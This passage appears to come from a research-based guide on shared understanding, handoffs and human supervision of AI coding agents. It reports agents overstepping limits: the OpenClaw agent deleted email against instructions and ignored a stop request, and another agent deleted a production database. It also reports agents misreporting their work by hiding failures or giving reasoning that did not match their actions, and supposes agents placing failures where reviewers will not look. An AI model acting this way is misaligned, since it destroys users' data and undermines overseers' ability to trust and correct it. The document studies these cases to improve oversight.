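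The same calculation works for the database job. Suppose the developer wants duplicates merged. Before the work starts, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent understands "clean up" the same way and a 20 per cent chance that it means to delete unused tables. Its first action is to list every table by the date a program last read it. An agent that means to merge records would do this 10 per cent of the time, and one that means to delete tables would do it 60 per cent of the time. The probability that it means to delete is now:

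(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60 per cent

One harmless query has tripled the probability of a mismatch, enough to trigger a warning before the agent had deleted anything. But the result depends heavily on how the agent is assumed to behave. If a careful agent that meant to merge records would also list the tables 40 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to 27 per cent, too low to trigger a warning.

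Seo and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart operations. After the patient comes off the heart-lung machine, an anaesthetist gives protamine to restore normal clotting. The drug must be given over 5 to 10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. An inexperienced anaesthetist may think the whole dose goes in at once, and a surgical drape keeps the surgeon from seeing the mistake. The researchers assumed that anaesthetists who understood the procedure would communicate more beforehand.

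In 155 of 300 simulated operations, the anaesthetist had the wrong idea. The method detected 119 of these, or 77 per cent, when the surgeon asked for the drug, before anyone gave it. However, it was right in only 66.3 per cent of all operations, which implies about 65 false alarms among the 145 teams whose models matched. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when a life is at stake, but a developer who got that many would probably start ignoring them.

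In a second simulation, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The method detected 76 per cent of the misunderstandings from the first few steps and 98.5 per cent from the complete record. As with the aircraft, the clearest evidence came when it was least useful, because by then the nurse might already have brought the wrong item.

These results are also close to a best case, because the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumed. Nobody has such a precise description of a language-model agent. A developer could estimate one by giving some copies of the agent one instruction and some the other, then counting how often each first action occurs, but the figures might change with the next version of the model. The method also compares only the understandings that someone has listed.

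### Finding mismatches in conversation

Partners who talk while they work leave evidence of what they believe as well as what they do. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four kinds of discrepancy between partners' beliefs. In the database case they would look like this:

- **Contradiction:** the developer believes that the agent needs approval to delete a table, and the agent believes that it doesn't.
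- **Omission:** the developer knows that the finance department uses the audit table, and the agent has no belief about it.
- **False belief:** the agent believes that nobody uses the audit table.
- **Unsupported belief:** the agent believes that a former employee created the table, and nothing in the records confirms or rules this out.

Comparing the two partners' beliefs can reveal contradictions and omissions, but finding a false belief that both share requires checking the facts.

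Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied these categories to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player had descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. A language model inferred each player's beliefs from transcripts of their conversation. It found 1,447 discrepancies over four eight-minute levels, between 44 and 176 per pair. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

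Omissions were almost inevitable in the game because each player had information that the other lacked. Many may have been harmless, so a warning system that flagged every omission would make it hard to notice the few that matter, such as one about the finance department's use of the table.

Pairs that averaged more discrepancies in the first three levels tended to have more in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that this may only show that some pairs have more discrepancies throughout. They checked the language model's judgements by comparing only two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 for identifying targets, while the other scored 8.

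Both of these methods rely on an outside observer to find the mismatch. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) has one of the partners find it instead. The agent tracks which plans it thinks will work, which plans its partner thinks will work, and what the partner believes about the agent's view. When these differ, it can either explain the difference or change its actions to fit the partner's plan. If the developer's plan is slower than the agent's but just as safe, the agent can follow it without saying anything.

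## Repairing a mismatch and handing work over

An agent that quietly follows the developer's plan instead of its own avoids a conflict but doesn't repair the mismatch. That is good enough when both plans are safe. Once the work has gone wrong, the partners have to find where their mental models diverged and correct at least one.

Suppose the developer reads the agent's list of proposed merges in the database job and finds two sisters combined into one customer because they share a phone number. A sensible repair has five steps:

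1. **Stop anything irreversible.** The developer withdraws the agent's permission to write to the live table. The agent can carry on reading.
2. **Have each side state its present picture.** The developer and the agent separately write down the goal, what counts as a duplicate, what is finished and what comes next. An agent that sees the developer's version first may simply repeat it.
3. **Find the first point of difference.** The sisters are only where the problem showed. Two days earlier, the developer told the agent to treat a shared phone number as proof of a duplicate in one batch of test records, and the agent has applied the rule ever since.
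4. **Correct the record both rely on.** The developer removes the phone rule from the project file, and the agent undoes every merge that depended on it.
5. **Confirm with a prediction or a small step.** The developer picks five new pairs of records, writes down what should happen to each, and compares this with what the agent proposes.

In the fourth step, it is natural to send the correction as another message, but it is safer to delete the phone rule than to add a line saying that it no longer applies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how leftover text affects eight models. In some versions of its 414 tasks, the user proposed a change and then rejected it, so the right answer stayed the same. Average accuracy still fell from 92 to 84 per cent when everything was in one message, and from 55 to 47 per cent when the task was spread over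 several. In a wider group of ten models, 60 per cent of the new errors after a rejected proposal contained the rejected content.

The evidence for this advice is weaker for coding agents. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through a history of repetitions, replacements and cancellations. The average success rate was 79 per cent with both methods. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of four equivalent histories, but some of those failures must be ordinary variation between runs. The study also covered only five tasks.

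People do most of the repairing. The practitioners Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed often had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong, reconstruct the missing assumptions and redirect the model. Asking the agent to write down its understanding of the task shifts some of that effort to the agent, but the person still has to judge whose understanding is right.

### Redirecting the agent or starting again

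The developer can correct the running agent or open a new session. The main case for a new session comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split 600 instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then said in later messages how fast he made snowballs and how fast they melted.

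Fifteen models scored 39 per cent lower on average when they received an instruction in separate pieces than when they received it all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single list lowered scores by only about 5 per cent, so the rewording explained little of the drop. The models' best runs became only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers.

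Laban and colleagues also tried restating everything at the end of the conversation, which is close to what a developer does when redirecting an agent. The scores below are GPT-4o's averages over four kinds of task.

| What the model received | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The pieces over several turns | 59.1 |
| The pieces over several turns, then all of them again in a last message | 76.6 |
| All the pieces in a new conversation | 90.9 |

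Restating the requirements recovered about half of the loss, and a new conversation recovered nearly all of it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask a confused model to gather everything they have told it into one summary, then start a new conversation with it. The developer should read the summary before using it, because it may attribute the agent's phone rule to the developer.

Models newer than GPT-4o still lose accuracy. In a retest by Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and to between 10 and 20 per cent for some models writing Python. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) used a harder test in which the simulated user also revised details and switched tasks.

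| Model and task | Test | All at once | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, four kinds of task | Chen and colleagues | 92% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, writing code | Chen and colleagues | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, database queries | Chen and colleagues | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, arithmetic problems | Tack and colleagues | 99% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, fixing bugs | Tack and colleagues | 86% | 80% |

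The loss now seems small for code, and the drop in bug fixing was three tasks out of 50. The database result probably overstates the loss. Five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 per cent on those queries over several turns, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a model with only 27 billion parameters. Scores this close suggest that something in the test was capping them. GPT-5.5 lost only 9 points on database queries in the test by Tack and colleagues.

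Coding agents can also recover when they get useful feedback. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), simulated developers responded to each attempt to fix a bug, sometimes vaguely and sometimes with a wrong theory of the cause. No agent solved more than 32 per cent of the 72 tasks in one turn, but GPT-6 Astra had solved 82 per cent by the eighth. Laban and colleagues' conclusion that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover" is therefore too strong for current coding agents. The experiment did not test whether starting a new session would have solved the bugs sooner.

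Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. Whatever the cause, training can close much of the gap. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100 per cent of it, so the advice to start again may soon be out of date.

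For now, the choice depends on how likely the session is to fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this rescued 50.9 per cent of the failures and spoiled 14.7 per cent of the successes. If p is the probability that a conversation is heading for failure, clearing the replies helps when

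0.509p > 0.147(1 − p),

which is when p is above about 22 per cent. The real threshold for a new session is higher, because the developer also has to prepare it and the agent has to reread the files.

Whether clearing the earlier replies helps also depends on the kind of work. It raised scores by about 22 points on tasks that call software tools but lowered them by 13 points on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. A coding agent's drafts are mostly in files, so the developer can clear the conversation and still keep the code that passes its tests.

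Redirecting makes sense when the mistake is recent and the agent gets the five new pairs right after one correction. If the agent fails that check, or if the conversation contains several replaced rules, a new session with a clean briefing is the better choice. This is consistent with Shaikh and colleagues' logs, in which a user who had just corrected a model was more likely to have to correct it again.

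### The smallest correction that explains a plan

Sometimes the only problem is that the agent's plan looks odd to the person. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat this as a difference between two planning models. The agent has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's. Its plan is best in its own model but not in the person's, so it searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan best there too.

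Suppose the developer expects the agent to merge duplicates directly in the live table, but it copies the table first. The developer thinks that merging takes 10 minutes, copying takes 20 and swapping the copy in takes 1. Unlike the developer, the agent knows that the billing run has locked the live table for the next 60 minutes and that copying takes only 5 minutes.

| Correction to the developer's model | Merging in the live table | Merging in a copy | Does the agent's plan look best? |
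|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 31 min | No |
| Copying takes 5 minutes | 10 min | 16 min | No |
| The table is locked for 60 minutes | 70 min | 31 min | Yes |
| Both | 70 min | 16 min | Yes |

The agent should mention the lock and leave out the copying time. That message is shorter than a list of every difference and more useful than repeating the steps of the plan.

However, a minimal explanation can fail when the person learns more. Suppose that swapping in the copy really takes 45 minutes. A developer who knows about the lock and then learns this will estimate 75 minutes for the copy and 70 for the alternative, so the plan will look wrong again, even though the copy really takes 60 minutes. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that no later correction can overturn. In this example, it would include the true copying time.

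They later tested the idea on people in a 2019 study with a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, and a commander outside had an old one. People who played the robot often explained its plans in ways that matched the method's categories, and gave more selective explanations when they had to be brief. People who played the commander could generally use the method's explanations to judge the robot's plan. Unlike a software project, the task had a fixed map and a short list of possible differences.

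The method also assumes that the agent's model is right. It was in the search-and-rescue task, because the researchers had given the robot the correct map. In the original database case, the same method would have made things worse. The agent could have truthfully explained that no program had read the audit table for ninety days, and a developer who had forgotten the audit might have agreed to the deletion. So before either partner adopts the other's model, someone should check the disputed fact against the database or with the finance department.

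### How three teams lost and rebuilt their shared understanding

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe what happens when repair is a regular part of the work. The first of their three settings was the scientific team whose agent questioned its members before they settled a specification. In these "question loops", the agent asked one question at a time while the team gathered around the session to agree on the answers. Three people gave different answers to one question, so the loop carried out the second repair step before anyone had acted on the difference.

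But much of the discussion that settled such questions never reached the agent or the written specification. When members passed agent-written code to colleagues in other fields, the code often showed what the agent had done but not why, so the recipient had to reconstruct the reasons before checking or continuing the work.

The second setting was a machine-learning team of researchers and managers, seven of whom took part in the study. The team set objectives every quarter, planned in two-week cycles and met weekly. Between meetings, people believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different views of the priorities or of what would count as success. They often found out only at the next meeting. Agents widened these differences by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

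The third setting was the researchers' own repository, which contained stale goals. A goal written for one meeting was a sound basis for that meeting's slides, but it was soon out of date even though its text had not changed.

From these settings and earlier research, Lindley and colleagues derive a cycle of four stages:

- **Build:** the partners establish enough shared understanding to take the next step.
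- **Act:** they use it, and their actions change the situation.
- **Drift:** their interpretations separate, which may be harmless or even useful.
- **Rebuild:** they renew a workable basis for acting, without necessarily agreeing on everything.

The stages can overlap. Lindley and colleagues recommend concentrating the rebuilding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread. In the database job, one such moment comes just before the merged copy replaces the live table. A check then is far more useful than the same check after each merge.

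The evidence for the cycle is thin. The two team studies had 11 participants in total, and the third case was the researchers' account of their own tools. The researchers used these cases to develop the framework and have not yet tried it on new work, so they have not measured whether teams that follow it make fewer mistakes. They also acknowledge that it is hard to judge when drift has become harmful.

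### When an agent hands work to itself

A handoff is consequential because the receiver has to act on a record without remembering how it came about. This applies both when one person or agent takes over from another and when the same agent starts a new session.

It can even happen within a session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary and continue from that. The summary tends to cover what has happened and what comes next, so it can easily leave out a rule about something that has not come up yet, such as "do not delete any table".

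Shortening the history does no harm if the summary is correct. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well three older models kept track of things like budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. With the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within twenty turns. When they received a summary of the current state instead, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But the summary came from a separate program and was always correct, whereas an agent that compresses its own memory has to rely on its own understanding.

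The decline was hard to notice from the models' replies because their internal coherence fell much less than their accuracy. An agent working from a bad summary may therefore sound as sensible as before, so the developer would do better to test it on a rule from early in the session.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case in which compression may have removed a rule is from 23 February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to SmarterArticles, she then connected it to her real email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting messages and carried on when she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

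Those events come from Yue's own account, and the cause is her inference. She thought the size of the real inbox had triggered compression and the summary had lost her instruction. This is plausible, since the same workflow had behaved well on a much smaller inbox. But the agent may instead have kept the instruction and disregarded it. Its later statement that it remembered the rule does not settle the matter. Only the text the agent was working from when it deleted the first message could show which explanation is right.

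Either way, letting the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox. The case also shows why the first repair step should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Withdrawing the agent's access works even if it ignores a message telling it to stop.

### What hospital handoffs can teach

Hospitals have much better evidence on handoffs. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014) studied nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada before and after they introduced a method called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who restates the main points.

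| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that could have been prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Harm that a better handoff could not have prevented barely changed, as one would expect if the programme caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the programme.

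The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors, which was significant at only six of the nine sites. The programme also included workshops, role play and observation by senior doctors, so the study does not show that a five-part template would have worked alone.

The analogy between doctors and agents has further limits. A doctor who takes over a patient has years of training and can examine the patient, so a gap in the note may not matter much, but an agent may know nothing about the finance department beyond what is in the note. An agent's restatement is also weaker evidence of understanding than a doctor's, because agents can explain a requirement correctly and then build something else. It is therefore useful to add a small test case to the restatement.

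A note can also include too little history or too much. The scientific team's handoffs suffered because they left out the reasons for decisions, but Chen and colleagues found that just mentioning a rejected option can mislead a model. A reasonable compromise is to put the reason beside each rule that still applies and keep rejected options in a separate file that people can consult but the agent does not load.

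The note below about the database job follows the I-PASS order. One session of the agent wrote it for the next, and the developer checked it.

> I stopped work at 16:10 on Tuesday. Nothing is urgent, and the live customer table is unchanged. Support staff phone some customers twice because the table contains duplicate records. The job is done when no two records share an email address, all dates are in year-month-day order and the billing tests pass. Two records belong to the same customer only if their email addresses match, because people in one household often share a phone number and a street address. I copied the table at 09:00 on Tuesday and merged 412 pairs in the copy. I compared 40 of the merges with the original records and found no mistakes. I have not checked the other 372, changed any dates or run the billing tests. Next, ask the support manager about the 31 pairs whose names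 differ. Then convert the dates, run the tests and send the developer the full list of merges. Do not change the live table until the developer has approved that list. Do not delete or empty any table. The finance department needs the audit table once a year, even though no program reads it in between. Only the developer can lift these limits. If anyone has edited a customer's record since 09:00 on Tuesday, copy it again before merging it. If the billing tests fail, stop and tell the developer which ones. Before you change anything, tell the developer what you will do first, what you may not touch, and what you would do with two records that have the same surname and phone number but different email addresses.

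## Supervising an agent while it works and when it has finished

Once a new session has picked up the work from the handoff note, the developer has to decide how closely to supervise the agent. They could watch it convert the dates, approve each command before it runs, or check the list of merges at the end. People describe all of these as keeping a "human in the loop". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) objects to treating this as a single safeguard, because the phrase can mean approving a plan, confirming one transaction, watching a stream of actions or investigating an accident. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, it is only notifying the person.

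Some work is too fast to supervise live. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The National Academies committee calls such cases "on-the-loop", meaning that people cannot expect to step in before an error happens but may still be able to switch the system off or change its behavior. A supervisor who wants more control has to decide in advance where the agent must stop.

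### Losing track of work that runs by itself

Even when a system works slowly enough to follow, people watching it tend to lose track of what it is doing and are less ready to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. For example, a developer who merges records by hand soon notices that members of a household share a phone number, but one who only watches a progress bar may first learn this from an angry customer and then have to work out which of 412 merges to distrust.

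*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) compares highly automated systems to tall trees, which fall hardest. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more at any stage of the work, from gathering and interpreting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper's main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also tended to know less about the current situation.

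Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of .51) and worse performance after a failure (−.34). Both correlations were stronger, at .68 and −.90, in experiments where the more automated system went beyond interpreting information and chose the action. The −.90 seems to average only two experiments, and rank correlations do not show how much worse people did. Still, coding agents go well beyond interpreting information, since they choose actions and also carry them out.

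Most of the participants were students, so the effect might not hold for experts doing real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, and their workload and handling of failures did not change as the theory predicts.

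Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test what happens when the automation itself fails, because the simulated fault was a stuck valve in the plant and the software guiding the operators kept working. They add that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. They concede that whether the trade-off extends to complex work is an open question. In another complex control setting, *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions.

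Both sides could be right about coding agents. An agent may well help a developer recover from a server failure, which resembles the stuck valve. The trade-off matters more when the agent itself has failed and the developer has to reconstruct what it did. But a developer usually has more time than a pilot. If a backup exists, they can stop the agent and spend an afternoon catching up, so being out of the loop does much less harm when the work is reversible.

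### Showing what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

One remedy is to make the agent's work easier to follow. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a three-level model of what an agent should show its supervisor. The levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

| Level | What the agent shows | Example from the database job |
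|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | It is merging duplicates in a copy of the customer table and will convert the dates next |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it is working under | It merges only records with the same email address, because households share phone numbers |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | The billing tests should pass, but 31 pairs have different names and may be separate customers |

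A review by members of the same research programme, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes several tests of the model. In one, students accepted or rejected an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. In another, they watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. The table compares these with a 2024 experiment in which students chose between two vehicles with the help of an automated recommendation.

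| Experiment | Effect of more transparency on performance | Trust | Workload | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle plans | Better decisions | Higher | No increase | No slower |
| Vehicle plans, repeated with a new display | Better decisions | Higher | No increase | Slower |
| Supply robot | Better understanding and prediction of the robot | Higher | No difference | – |
| Choice of vehicle | More correct advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected | Higher | Lower | Faster |

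Professionals also seem to benefit from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload.

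More detail can also make supervision worse. In a further experiment from the 2018 review, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people were less likely to accept its advice uncritically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information ("1 hour"), people did about as badly as those given no reason. The researchers suspect that people did not know how to interpret the time. The two groups that performed worse reported more trust in the agent, so a supervisor's trust in an agent is a poor measure of how well they are supervising it.

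The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) matters most for supervision because a supervisor's main job is to catch mistakes. The 131 students each made 200 choices, and the recommendation was wrong a quarter of the time. The detailed display made these errors visible. For instance, if the system had overlooked rain on one route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. With this display, people accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They seem to have treated the graph as a reason to agree and seldom checked it against the map.

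Labels showing the system's confidence did not help overall. Students who saw that it was only "somewhat" confident rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct.

### Whether the agent's account matches its work

In these experiments, researchers built the displays and could make them reflect what the system had calculated. A language-model agent writes its own plans, reasoning traces and reports, and any of them may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which an agent's written reasoning did not match what drove its actions, and other work in which agents hid failures by making up files or substituting one source for another.

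Developers notice some of this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes one who thought an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time but still sounded confident, though this is one person's impression and not a measurement. Plans have a similar weakness, since participants in the 2025 plan-editing experiment trusted flawed plans almost as much as good ones.

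The most reliable record of an agent's work is one the agent does not write. Suppose the agent reports that it changed only the customer table. Its plan and reasoning trace may support that, but the database log lists every table that changed. Few people would read the whole log, so a short program can compare it with the list of permitted tables in a second, leaving the developer to read only the exceptions. When the log shows something odd, the trace is still useful for finding out what the agent was trying to do.

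### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

The first takes place before the developer gives the agent a task. Developers wrote instruction files and listed things the agent must never delete, though some just used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did.

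Next, developers drafted plans with the agent and broke jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer who had stopped supervising an agent closely found that it had made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgotten it hours later and decided differently elsewhere. Another sometimes wrote the central piece of code by hand when planning with the agent was not leading to the intended solution.

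The developers rarely monitored the agent live, and the researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. They relied on signs such as an unusually long run. When they did catch an agent going wrong, their corrections often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

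Developers talked about reviewing the agent's finished work more than any other form of supervision. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was harder than the developers had expected, because they had not written the code. One spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. Each correction meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something else.

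To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the database job |
|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of what the agent did | The plan says to merge only matching email addresses, but the agent also merges matching phone numbers |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The billing tests pass even though the audit table is gone |
| Skim the output for anything odd | The mistaken merges look like all the others |
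| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer accepts its claim that no law requires the company to keep old addresses |

Some developers had better versions of these shortcuts. One argued that people could stop reading code, but only if they took full responsibility for checking the tests. Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. This helps only if the two agents do not make the same mistakes.

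Skimming and sampling usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones. In the handoff note, the agent reported that it had compared 40 of its 412 merges with the original records and found no mistakes. If 21 of the 412 were wrong, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time, but if only five were wrong, that chance would fall to about 40 per cent. The developer would do better to start with the households, where the agent has made mistakes before.

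Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent does. This is plausible, but they did not check how many errors developers missed by using them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. The developers gave their agents small tasks, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a job that runs overnight.

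### What people approve and when they interrupt

Usage logs cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

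Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to intervening when something needs correcting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). But 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. A rising interruption rate is therefore only partly evidence of active oversight. It is also compatible with the interviews, since people can interrupt a slow agent without reading anything it has written.

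Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the rest of the system, but they suggest that irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to review them all.

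Approving everything is much harder to justify. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Most commands are harmless, so users could be right to approve nearly all of them. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

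| Who blocked the dangerous command? | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and an automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the human approvals added almost nothing. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through without reading would also have reached 50 requests sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure.

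Anthropic ran this study to support a product change, and in August 2026 it began making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own systems. The commands could also be recognised as dangerous from their text alone. By contrast, a command to delete the audit table would look routine unless the reader, human or automated, knew what the finance department used the table for. The study is strong evidence that people are bad at reading long series of similar requests, but it does not show that an automated check can replace what people know.

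### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond the tedium of approval screens, "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The person begins to approve steps by habit. Over months, they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill needed to spot mistakes, and new staff may never acquire that skill.

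They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, approvals from tired reviewers become part of the training signal. Agents would then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would tire and mislead reviewers further. An agent that could predict which parts reviewers overlook might even learn to put its failures there.

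Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. A reviewer might write down their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. The agent could present finished pieces of work in batches. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the job without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

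The opposing view is that nobody needs to pay constant attention, because automated checks can stop dangerous commands, tests can catch faulty code, and better agents will make fewer mistakes, leaving people to deal with the exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree about the tools, but reply that explanations can make people too trusting, that no interface removes the strain of a long session, and that more agreeable agents may be harder to question. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will solve the problem if the raters are tired.

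For routine commands, the evidence favours automated checks over manual approval. Anthropic's testers were worse than the automated check at catching dangerous commands, even before they had seen many requests. In a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The session data is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose which mode to work in and the sample left out unflagged sessions.

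The evidence that agents cause lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The testers' catch rate fell within one session, which may reflect a temporary lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill. Skill loss is still worth guarding against, because better agents would make it harder to notice. A reviewer who sees one mistake a month gets little practice at finding mistakes and has few chances to notice that they have stopped looking.

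Automated checks also depend on the rules people give them. A program can protect the audit table only if someone knows the table matters and writes a rule for it. So it makes sense to let software read the commands and to spend the time saved on goals, limits and the few irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Where to put the checkpoints

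A checkpoint, like a message, is worth having only if it is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that replacing the live customer table would go wrong, and that fixing it would take 40 hours. The expected loss is 120 minutes. A 20-minute review that catches 60 per cent of such mistakes saves 72 minutes on average. A tired reviewer who catches only 5 per cent saves 6 minutes, which is less than the review takes. Unnecessary requests for approval can therefore make the necessary ones less valuable by tiring the reviewer.

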